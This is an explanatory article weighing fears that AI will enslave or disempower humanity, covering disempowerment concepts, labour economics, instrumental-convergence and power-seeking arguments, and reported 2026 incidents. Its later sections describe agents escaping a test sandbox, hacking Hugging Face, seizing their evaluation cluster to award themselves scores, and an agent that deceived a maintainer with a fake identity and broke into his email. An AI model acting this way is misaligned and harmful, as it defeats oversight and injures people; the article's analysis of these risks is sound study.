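# Fears that AI will enslave humanity, and whether faster development makes that more likely

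## What "enslaved by AI" and "faster development" can mean

People who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will enslave humanity worry that machines built as tools will one day decide what happens to people, and that nobody will be able to reverse it. Science-fiction writers have told versions of this story for about a century. In the 2020s, as AI systems learned to write, program and do office work, researchers, legislators and heads of AI companies began to voice the same fear. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, warned that humanity could lose control of machines far more capable than any person, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded by demanding that Congress pause advanced AI development.

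Warnings of this kind claim both that AI could come to rule people and that hurrying its development makes this more likely. Someone can accept one claim and doubt the other, believing that AI will end up in charge at any pace, or that the danger is remote but haste still adds to it. Both claims are vague. "Enslave" can mean at least four different outcomes, and "speed makes it more likely" often stands in for two other claims about speed that need different evidence.

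### Four outcomes under one word

Subordination is a convenient umbrella term for any lasting state in which AI systems, not people, decide what happens to people. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider people permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. A ministry that lets software decide benefit claims, but could take the job back next year, does not meet that test.

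The outcome closest to the ordinary meaning of slavery is forced labour, in which AI systems hold people and make them work. Tim Coulson, a zoologist at Oxford, imagined this in an essay for *The European*, which Hohmann quotes by way of a newspaper summary in *Oxford University professor predicts AI will 'enslave humanity like animals'*. Coulson pictured people on treadmills, rowing machines and stationary bikes, generating electricity for data centres. He offered this as a fear, not a finding. His reasoning shows how forced labour differs from extinction. A master who depends on workers has a reason to keep them alive, so while AI still needs humanity, "it would be daft to wipe us out".

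AI systems could rule by force even if people were not useful to them. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control that people did not grant and can no longer take back. "Force" is meant loosely here, since they could gain control through hacking or deception instead of weapons. They might then put people to work, confine them, or mostly ignore them. They might also kill them, which is why many writers discuss takeover and extinction together. Sienicki and Sienicki object to treating the two as one, because human populations are scattered, depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and in some cases could adapt after a disaster that destroyed every government. Explaining how AI systems would seize power is therefore not enough to show that all of these populations would die.

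People could also lose their influence without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen step by step in the economy, culture and the state, as AI replaces human labour and thought in each. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people in such a world could remain numerous and materially prosperous, and keep their elections and parliaments, yet have no effective say.

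Finally, people might agree to a handover, in which they deliberately give AI systems final authority over collective decisions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commentary on the work of Kulveit and colleagues, includes a defence of the idea on the grounds that human beings are selfish and often incompetent, and that an AI that shared their aims might govern better. Wang disagrees, writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". A handover would be subordination rather than ordinary delegation if people could not revoke it whenever they liked. Even so, a benevolent AI government could keep everyone alive and comfortable for as long as it lasted.

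One of the four outcomes can lead to another. Coulson's story begins with people relying on AI for dull everyday tasks, a loss of influence without force, and ends with people in harness.

Writers also disagree about whether extinction counts as disempowerment. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, treats it as one example of permanent disempowerment. Others treat the two separately because only living people can be powerless. An estimated probability of "disempowerment" therefore may or may not include extinction.

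### What people would lose

Another way to sort the outcomes is by which power people would lose. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three losses, which he calls domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. One party can get another to do things they would not otherwise do, and has no proper claim to that control. Not all power over people is illegitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their benefit. A coach who locked away the players' passports and worked them for his own profit would dominate them. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, which Philip Pettit revived, unchecked power is enough for domination, so these players would be unfree even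 in a season when the coach was kind. Bales words his definition similarly but takes no side on whether unchecked power is enough. He concentrates on active domination, in which AI systems use their power over people.

Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a decent daily life, which means getting food and shelter, forming friendships, and doing things that seem worth doing. For example, if a factory upstream drains a village's river, the villagers cannot stay, even though nobody gives them orders.

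Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A foreign resident who has a good job and a pleasant flat but cannot vote experiences this on a small scale. In Bales's own example, people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation in which people have no part. He grants that some would not call this disempowerment.

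Bales sets extinction aside but notes that it is linked to disenfranchisement in both directions. Extinction would leave no people to shape anything, and if people no longer make the important decisions, humanity loses a safeguard it now takes for granted, namely that most decision-makers want the species to continue.

The classification explains why some of the four outcomes look much milder than others. Forced labour is active domination, and it also incapacitates people if the work consumes their lives. A takeover dominates and disenfranchises people but might leave daily life much as it was, since the rulers could be content to keep a few dangerous technologies out of human hands, as governments already do with their citizens. Gradual disempowerment and a handover are both mainly disenfranchisement. Whether a handover is also domination depends on whether consent makes the power legitimate,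 as it does for the honourable coach. People could be comfortable in any outcome that does not incapacitate them.

None of these losses follows merely from AI systems becoming powerful, and Bales identifies the assumption that they do as a mistake in the simplest version of the argument. The usual reason to expect AI systems to acquire power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. But these resources give power *to* do things, which one party can gain without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer may become rich while her patients become healthy. Power *over* people is different, since illegitimate control always has a victim. The argument therefore needs a further step, such as AI systems using their abilities to control people or taking resources that people need.

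Much then depends on how broad the systems' goals are. A program with the goal of advising on one share trade within the next minute has no use for the world's land and factories, but one with the goal of making as much money as possible, by any method and without end, might have a use for them. Bales considers the existing arguments for expecting such unlimited goals speculative. He concludes that the case for expecting radical disempowerment is relatively strong if the assumptions of the most worried writers hold. Whether those assumptions hold is unsettled.

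### Four technical terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Many takeover scenarios assume it, but people could lose control to much weaker systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people would lose control if AI disrupted the food supply badly enough, even if no AI system gained control.

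An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks using tools, with little supervision. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent chooses a step, acts, examines the result and continues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026, agents at the company completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

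Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A system with a poorly specified objective can be misaligned and behave dangerously without being conscious or hostile, which is why Sienicki and Sienicki consider "will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. OpenAI uses the term more broadly, to mean AI accelerating the development of future AI. A company can therefore report signs of RSI in the broader sense while people still direct its research, as OpenAI says its people do.

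### Three claims about speed

"Faster development" means that AI capabilities improve more quickly, and recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the main reason to expect that they will. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the gain, as the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

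Naam disputes these measurements in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real work. METR found a similar unevenness in another study that month, when it asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A doubling of pace on a capability index is therefore weak evidence of a doubling in the judgement needed to run a company or a state.

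The claim that faster development raises the risk can mean that AI would subordinate humanity sooner, that it would be more likely to do so, or that the subordination would be worse if it happened. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Faster development can bring an AI takeover sooner without making it more probable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first AI system able to take control of the world has a one-in-ten chance of being misaligned and doing so, whenever it appears. If faster development produces that system in 2035 instead of 2060, the possible disaster comes 25 years earlier, which matters a great deal to anyone alive in 2035, but its probability is still one in ten.

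Forecasts with a deadline hide this difference, because a higher probability may reflect only an earlier date. In the same example, the probability of a takeover *by 2050* is 10% on the fast timetable and zero on the slow one, so a forecaster would report that speed had raised the risk. Dung's argument has such a deadline, since it concerns disempowerment by 2100.

For speed to change the odds themselves, it has to change something besides the calendar. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a simple way to think about what that might be. They define a gap:

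gap = what AI systems can do − what people and institutions can do to understand, limit and stop them

If AI capability grows faster than the controls on it, the gap between them widens. If development doubles in speed and the work of testing, monitoring and regulation does too, perhaps because AI helps with it, each level of capability arrives in half the time with the same gap as before. On this account, subordination may come sooner but is no more probable. If regulators and safety researchers keep to their old pace, each new level of capability arrives with weaker controls, and the odds may worsen. The dispute about probability is largely over which of these cases is closer to the truth. The gap is still a figure of speech, because nobody has a common scale for capability and control, and Sienicki and Sienicki add that a widening gap can still leave an adequate margin of safety.

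Speed might also make the outcome of losing control worse without making the loss more likely. On the slow timetable, people might have had decades to write legal protections and build institutions that keep them fed and free in daily life even after they lose the power to decide. On the fast timetable, the same loss of control could end in forced labour or death. Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula for the probability of permanent loss through a catastrophe. It is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the probability that people then fail to preserve or recover what matters (survival, a working civilisation and a say in its future). If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and people would fail in 20% of such cases, the probability of permanent loss is 2%. If haste left them less prepared and they would fail in half, it is 5%, although the catastrophe is no more likely. Anyone who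 says that speed makes things "more probable" therefore has to specify which event they mean. The formula also leaves out every path to permanent loss that involves no catastrophe, so Sienicki and Sienicki count gradual disempowerment separately.

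## Whether AI would have any use for human labour

Slave-owners have mostly kept slaves because the slaves produced more than they cost to feed, house and guard. If AI systems pursued their goals efficiently, whatever those goals were, they would put people to work only if the labour was worth more to them than the resources needed to keep and guard the workers.

### Domestication

Coulson argued in November 2026 that AI would have a use for human labour, at least for a time. As Hohmann summarises his argument, AI would still rely on people to service its data centres, maintain its energy supply and build new machines, so it would use them much as people have used farm animals. Coulson writes that "slowly we become enslaved to it". He expects that once people rely on AI for routine tasks, it will ask them to do the jobs it cannot do, and that these requests will eventually become orders.

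The comparison with farm animals also shows how the arrangement could end. Farmers kept oxen because they could plough while living on grass, which people cannot eat. Once tractors ploughed more cheaply, farmers stopped keeping draught animals. The United States had roughly 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. By Coulson's argument, too, people are protected only while AI needs them.

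In a February 2026 lecture at Gresham College, Matt Jones, who leads a research team at Swansea University, used pets to think about how AI might domesticate people. A pet depends on its owner for everything and usually produces nothing. People in that position would be subordinate without being slaves in the literal sense, and the AI systems would need some reason other than output to spend resources on keeping them.

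In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock suggests that AI would not need force because people already serve it willingly. He imagines a fairly dim AI that decides to use people and persuades them that the work is their own idea. It has them build power stations, memory and advanced chips, and mine rare earths, which is too messy for robots. It also gets them to carry phones everywhere and put their weapons under AI control. Stock points out that people are already doing these things, and asks why a superintelligence would get rid of such cheap servants. He does not believe in the doom scenarios himself, and offers the story as a thought experiment.

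Much of Stock's list describes real activity, but it is weak evidence that people serve AI. The engineers who build data centres work for companies, which pay them in the hope of selling something to other people. They would do the same even if no AI system had any plans. People also drill for oil, pave their cities and repair cars at weekends, and few would conclude that they serve cars. The story is more persuasive on a narrower point, which is that an AI system, like a human employer, would have little need to guard people it could pay or talk into a job.

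Stock also doubts that AI would compete with people for the Earth, since machines do best in a cold vacuum and have no use for water. If he is right, AI systems might eventually do much of their work in space. Human workers would be a poor choice there, because they would need air, water and food from Earth.

### People as a source of energy

Coulson's treadmills and stationary bikes are the easiest part of his argument to check. A healthy adult can pedal at about 75 watts for a working day. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by a research institute that tracks the industry, gives the computing equipment at Colossus 2, a data centre that xAI runs in Memphis, a capacity of about 946 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. To supply Colossus 2 by bicycle would take:

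946,000,000 watts ÷ 75 watts per person ≈ 12.6 million people pedalling at once

With eight-hour shifts, the total is about 38 million people, roughly the population of Poland. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, is larger than Colossus 2, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, and would need 41 million people. These figures exclude cooling and any energy lost in the generators.

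The cyclists would also have to eat. In eight hours at 75 watts, each of them delivers 0.6 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Muscles turn only about a quarter of the energy they use into motion, so the pedalling takes about 2.4 kWh of food. The body uses roughly another 1.9 kWh a day to stay alive. Each person therefore eats about 4.3 kWh of food a day, or some 3,700 kilocalories, and delivers 14% of that energy by pedalling. Farming, transporting and cooking the food takes more energy still.

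An AI system that already had the food would get more electricity by burning it. A power station that converts 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity would produce 1.5 kWh from the same ration, two and a half times what the cyclist supplies. A 400-watt solar panel in a moderately sunny place also produces about 1.5 kWh in a day. At ten cents per kWh, the electricity from a full day of pedalling is worth six cents.

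Tapping people's body heat, as the machines do in *The Matrix*, would not help an AI, because a body can give off only the energy it took in as food, at a temperature too low to drive a turbine efficiently. Inverse (2023) reports that critics of the film have called the idea "woefully inefficient". Engines were supplying more power than human muscle long before anyone worried about AI. In 1940 the designer Buckminster Fuller coined the term "energy slave" for the amount of machine energy that replaces one person's work. He estimated that the world had 36 billion of them, or 17 for each person alive at the time.

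These sums depend on how bodies use food, so a more capable AI would not change them. The power-station part of Coulson's fear can therefore be set aside. His claim that AI needs people to build and repair things is much stronger, because a repair can be worth far more than the energy it takes.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of staying alive

A common reply to the claim that machines will make human labour worthless is the principle of comparative advantage, which economists trace to David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because what matters is how much of one good each must give up to produce another. Suppose that a robot and a person can each spend a day either testing circuit boards or packing boxes:

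| | Boards tested in a day | Boxes packed in a day | Boards given up per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The robot is a hundred times better at testing and ten times better at packing. But packing a box takes the robot as long as testing two boards, whereas it takes the person only as long as testing a fifth of a board. If the person packs five of the robot's boxes, the robot saves a tenth of a day and can test ten more boards, while the person tests one fewer. Both the person and the robot's owner gain at any price per box worth between 0.2 and 2 tests.

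This reasoning is correct, but it does not guarantee that the person can live on what they earn. A day of the person's work replaces a tenth of a robot's day, so the owner will never pay more than a tenth of what a robot's day costs. If a robot's day costs $100, the person can earn up to $10 a day. If that cost falls to $10, the person can earn at most $1. If food and shelter cost $3 a day, the person then cannot survive by packing boxes, despite still having a comparative advantage in it. If training and supervising the person costs more than $1 a day, the owner will not make the trade at all.

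Human wages could hold up if machines stayed scarce. A shortage of chips or electricity would keep robot labour expensive, so owners would reserve their machines for the most valuable jobs and leave others to people. However, those owners might bid up the price of land and energy, which people need to survive. Comparative advantage alone does not determine which effect would be larger. Even without a job, someone who owned shares in the robots or received a public payment from their output could live well.

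The ceiling applies to slaves as much as to employees. A slave who produces $1 worth of output a day and costs $3 a day to keep alive loses the master $2 a day, even if guarding costs nothing.

### When coercion pays

A worker whose output does cover their keep may still not be worth enslaving, because the master could hire them instead. If a worker produces the same amount either way, the comparison is:

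gain from coercing instead of hiring = wage of a free worker − cost of keeping a slave − cost of enforcement

Coercion is therefore most tempting when free workers are expensive. Evsey Domar explained serfdom this way in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). Where land is plentiful, a peasant can leave and farm alone, so a landowner has to offer about as much as the peasant could grow independently, and has little left over. Landowners can live off other people's work only if the government forbids peasants to leave. Domar thought this fitted Russia, where serfdom tightened as the country expanded into open steppe. In a crowded country, competition for work pushes wages down towards subsistence, so a landowner gains little by owning workers.

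Domar did not claim that scarce labour is enough to produce serfdom. The Black Death made workers scarce across western Europe in the fourteenth century, yet serfdom declined there. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky show in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) how scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. In their model, an employer can spend money on force, which makes refusing a job worse for the worker. When labour is scarce, its products sell for more, so employers have more to gain from forcing people to work hard. But workers who get away can earn more elsewhere, which makes them harder to hold. Coercion increases if the first effect is larger than the second.

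Neither work is about AI, so applying them to AI is an inference. Suppose a worker produces goods worth $50 a day, a free worker earns $45, and a slave costs $5 to keep and $10 to guard. An employer profits by $5 a day from hiring and $35 from coercing. If machines can make the same goods for $4, nobody will pay more than $4 for the goods, which is less than the $5 it costs to keep the slave, even with no guards.

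Abundant machine labour would also make coercion easier in some ways. If nobody is hiring, people who escape have nowhere to earn a living, and cameras and robots could make guarding very cheap. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion increases when workers have worse alternatives, and cheaper force would probably increase it too. But even free enforcement would not make a person's output worth more than the food that person eats. Where output is still worth slightly more, people with no alternative would probably take the job for their keep, as in Domar's crowded countries, and a master would gain almost nothing by owning them.

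This is a reason to doubt that AI would enslave people for long, but it also undermines Coulson's reason for thinking that AI would keep them alive, which was that it needed their work. If their work becomes worthless, people's survival depends on whether the AI systems value them for something else or whether people can still protect themselves.

An AI system that valued control for its own sake might also coerce people even if this used more resources than their labour produced. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. Boudry and Friederich dispute this in *The Selfish Machine*. Selection does not always favour dominance. Dog breeders selected the more docile animals for thousands of years, and AI developers do something similar when they discard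 disobedient models, although they may also select models that only seem obedient. A drive to dominate is also different from a drive to make others work, as with a dominant baboon that chases its rivals away from food but does not make them gather more.

A separate danger is that people could use AI to enslave other people. A government, for example, could use it to watch a labour camp and punish anyone who slowed down. The prisoners would be slaves in the full sense, but the government would still decide what happened to them, so this would not be subordination to AI.

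### While AI still depends on people

The economic case against enslavement depends on machines being able to do the work. In 2026 they cannot do all of it. People mine the metals, run the chip factories, lay the cables and replace the servers that fail. Until robots can take over these jobs cheaply, an AI system trying to expand would have good reason to use human labour.

People also supply much of the information that AI systems learn from. UnHerd's *Ruled by AI* (2019) compares this labour to that of the humans used as an energy source in *The Matrix*. Amazon employed thousands of people to listen to, transcribe and label recordings from its Alexa voice assistant. Companies usually sent such work to countries with low wages, but this was difficult for Finnish, which few people outside Finland speak. One start-up arranged with the Finnish authorities for prisoners to do the Finnish work.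 The authorities apparently preferred this to metalwork because it involved no tools that could be used as weapons.

The Finnish case fits Domar's reasoning, since an employer who found free workers expensive turned to people who could not leave. It is also the closest of these examples to captive labour for AI, but a company wanted the data, a state held the prisoners, and the software had no part in either decision. According to UnHerd, AI would need new human labels for each new kind of task. Later language models instead learned many tasks from ordinary unlabelled text, though physical work has been harder to replace.

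Even if AI needed human workers, it might not be able to force them to work. An AI system without many robots would need human guards, and would have to pay or persuade them. Some of the most important work is also hard to extract by force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find coercion less viable in industries where workers have to invest in skills specific to the job. Chip factories depend on such skills, and a process engineer could disguise sabotage as one of the ordinary faults that ruin chips every week. As long as AI depends on such people, they could also stop maintaining it.

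Hiring people would be simpler than enslaving them, and AI agents have begun to do it. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, people advertise their skills, location and hourly rate, and AI agents can book them for errands in the physical world. This resembles the middle stage of Coulson's story, in which AI asks people to do what it cannot. Unlike slaves, these people choose to list themselves, can turn down jobs, and are paid by whoever runs the agent. An agent might instead deceive or threaten someone into helping, but it would not need such a website to do that.

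Coulson's next stage, in which machines give the orders, has a closer parallel in work that software already manages. Ride-hailing and delivery apps assign jobs, set prices and can suspend workers whose ratings fall. *Good Gig, Bad Gig* (2019), by Alex Wood and colleagues, draws on interviews about a related kind of work, with 107 people in six countries in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa who did remote jobs through online platforms. Customer ratings and ranking algorithms largely determined who got more work. Many workers had considerable freedom over how and when they worked, and their tasks were varied, but the same system could also leave them with low pay, irregular hours and too little sleep.

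These workers are not slaves, because nobody owns them and they can quit. But that freedom may not protect them much if quitting means they can't pay the rent. A platform that can close a worker's account without explanation or appeal has unchecked power over that worker, which republican philosophers call domination. That power belongs to the company, which wrote the rules and can change them. The arrangement would begin to resemble Coulson's fear if even the company's managers could no longer change the rules.

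Software can collect data about people without managing them. In his Gresham College lecture, Jones described a system his team at Swansea built for the homes of older adults. It showed the residents their own data as heatmaps, physical objects and AI-written stories, and left them to decide what it meant. It could instead have watched for signs of decline and called in outsiders.

Literal enslavement by AI would make economic sense only during a limited period when AI systems were strong enough to hold people by force but machines were still too scarce or expensive to replace them. Such a period is possible because a program can be copied in minutes but a factory takes years to build. Software could therefore become very capable well before there were enough robots to maintain the computers it runs on. Faster progress in software alone could lengthen the period, while faster progress in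 robotics could shorten it. Even during this period, AI systems with money might find it cheaper to pay people than to guard them.

The dependence could also run the other way, with people relying on AI. Stock imagines a superintelligence that grows tired of its human servants and decides to get rid of them without using weapons. It waits a hundred years while people let AI run their vehicles, commerce, factories and homes, then turns itself off everywhere at once without warning. In that story people have done all the work willingly, and by the end they cannot live without the system they built.

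## How AI systems could seize power

An AI system could have a reason to take control from people even if it had no use for their labour. Since the late 2000s, several researchers have argued that a capable system could achieve almost any goal more effectively if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Because people hold most of the resources and can switch the system off, they argue, it would gain by overpowering them, and would succeed if it were capable enough. The system need not be hostile, but the argument assumes that training can give it goals its developers never intended, since a system with exactly their goals would have no reason to fight them.

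### Why most goals would favour taking control

A system has a goal, in the minimal sense used here, if it picks actions by the results it predicts and tries another route when something blocks the first. A chess program, for example, has the goal of checkmate. An agent that works on a project for days needs such goals to get past obstacles, and companies pay for agents because they can do this.

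In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot that does whatever leads to the most wins. Such a robot would try to stop its designers from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. It would also try to get more computing power and copy itself onto other machines. It would resist having its goal changed, because if someone reprogrammed it to play draughts, it would win fewer chess games. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

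The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He separates final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Under what he calls instrumental convergence, systems with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones, such as surviving, keeping their final goals unchanged, reasoning better and acquiring resources. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not automatically care about people. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made much the same point in Toronto in November 2026, saying that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

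Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot ordered to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, the robot would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell also named the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. People wanted the timber, farmland and minerals where gorillas lived, and never set out to rule the gorillas themselves.

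The comparison between gorillas and humans shows that one species can lose control of its future to another without hostility. It is weaker as a forecast for AI, because people design AI systems and can test them before release and choose which ones to keep, while gorillas had no such control over humans.

The argument also applies only to some goals. As Bales observed, a program that advises on a single share trade would not benefit from controlling the world's factories. Russell thinks designers could avoid the problem in more ambitious systems by leaving them uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would treat someone's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was doing something wrong, so allowing the shutdown would serve its own goals better than resisting. Nobody knows how to give a large language model this kind of uncertainty reliably, but in principle a capable system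 need not resist being switched off.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and four colleagues expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that earns as much reward as possible over time. They define power as the agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals from its current state.

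A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose that an agent cares only about where it ends up. It can let someone switch it off, which leaves it in one final state for ever, or it can stay on and later choose between three other final states. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four final states. In six of them, being off earns the most. In the other 18 the agent should stay on:

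share of goals that favour staying on = 18 ÷ 24 = 75%

If staying on gave the agent a choice of 99 final states instead of three, the share would be 99%. It has no desire to survive in either case. Staying on leaves more options open, so the best option is more likely to be among them.

The general theorem applies to environments with certain symmetries. However the rewards are distributed in such an environment, at least half of the possible rearrangements of those rewards make it optimal to keep more options open. The main condition is roughly that everything the agent could reach by the route with fewer options has a counterpart on the route with more.

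Three assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real AI. The agent must behave optimally, which no trained system does, and it must know its environment completely. The third assumption is in the phrase "most goals", which counts possible goals as if developers assigned rewards at random, when they choose them deliberately. If they reward a system for stopping on request, they are trying to pick one of the six arrangements in which being off is best, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often they will fail. A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drops the first assumption and covers many suboptimal agents, but it also does not establish which goals training produces. Turner has since warned against using the theorems as evidence about trained systems.

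The theorems are also about an agent's power to do things, rather than its power over people. An agent that keeps its options open controls people only if they are in the way. The mathematics therefore supports Omohundro's reasoning about off switches and resources, but the likelihood of a takeover depends on what AI systems actually learn.

### How training for high scores could lead to a takeover

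Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The developers see the scores, but they cannot directly read what the system has learned to aim for.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same score as going for the coin throughout training.

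Paul Christiano argues that something similar could end in an AI takeover. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He later led safety work at the US government's AI testing centre, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that rapidly accelerating capabilities could lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He explained his reasons at length that November in the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto.

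Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and "call[ing] the shots" on Earth as people do now. In the transcript he and Wiblin published, he said an ordinary person or Donald Trump would have as little hope of stopping them as one private citizen would have of stopping the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during or soon after a takeover, but his definition does not require it. Even if everyone lived, he would count it as the end of human self-determination. He sees a high risk of a takeover within three years, and roughly even odds if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can.

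His first lecture traced the danger to training systems to get high scores. On a hard task, cheating may score better than honest work, so training can teach a system to cheat. If developers penalise the cheating they catch, some systems stop, but others learn to cheat in ways that are harder to catch. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano made a broader version of this claim in September, warning that reinforcement learning could reward agents for gaining power and resources and for hiding what they do.

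An AI system that could take over the grading of its own work could give itself any score it liked. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reasons that the company would object if it found out, so the system might take control of the company's computers to avoid discovery. It would then have to defend that control against anyone who might undo it, which could eventually include governments. The system would seek power over people only to protect its score.

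The early stages are much better supported than the later ones. Developers have often caught models cheating on tests, but nobody has seen one try to take over a state to protect a score. The reasoning also has a gap, because a system that aims only for a high score on the present task has no use for power once the task is over, just as the share-trading program has no use for next year's profits. A takeover would require a system that also aims for future scores, or that keeps guarding a score indefinitely. thezvi lists several other possible outcomes. The system might collect its reward and do nothing more with the computers, or decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice in time. He thinks many readers will doubt above all that such an incident could grow until nobody could reverse it.

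### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment of a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was a secondary aim.

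The agents also took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation, according to Christiano and Wiblin. Head Topics' *Paul Christiano Warns of High AI Accident Risk* adds that they gave themselves high scores. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and the company did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

None of this requires malice. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, compares the agents to schools that teach to the test, because they found ways to earn OpenAI's rewards without doing what OpenAI intended. That fits Christiano's account of where the danger begins. He thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

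The agents also had far too little power to resist OpenAI for long once it knew what was happening. OpenAI had given them hacking tasks, so their readiness to break into computers is less surprising than it would be in agents assigned to book flights. It is more worrying that hundreds of agents worked together on something nobody had asked for.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found an agent that treated a person as an obstacle. In Field's retelling of Christiano's account, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, while working on an assigned challenge. A human maintainer, who decided which changes to accept, stood in its way. The agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's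 email.

The agent in the British case lied to a person and applied social pressure, which the July agents had not done. In other respects the case was further from a takeover. It involved one agent and an invented supporter rather than hundreds of agents, the agent was trying to finish an assigned challenge, and nothing in Field's account suggests that it sought lasting control over the maintainer or anyone else.

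Both incidents show that agents will sometimes deceive people, break into computers and organise among themselves without being told to, which critics could once dismiss as speculation. Neither establishes how likely a takeover is. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says that the incidents so far have caused "very small-scale harms", but he worries about the same behaviour in much more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks.

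Developers will presumably correct the faults behind these attacks, and people will disagree about whether the corrections worked or only taught agents to hide their behaviour better. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* predicted that if AI systems could deceive, warning signs would probably appear but might be ambiguous, and companies would be in a hurry to interpret them favourably.

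### Whether AI is bred like a domestic animal

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that people who expect AI to seize power are projecting their own evolutionary history onto machines. Natural selection rewarded organisms that fought for food, territory and mates, so animals often try to dominate one another, but AI systems have no such ancestry. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, he argues that intelligence will not make AI domineering, because equally intelligent beings can have entirely different aims, or none, and might sit idle. Bostrom relies on nearly the same premise to argue that intelligence will not make AI kind.

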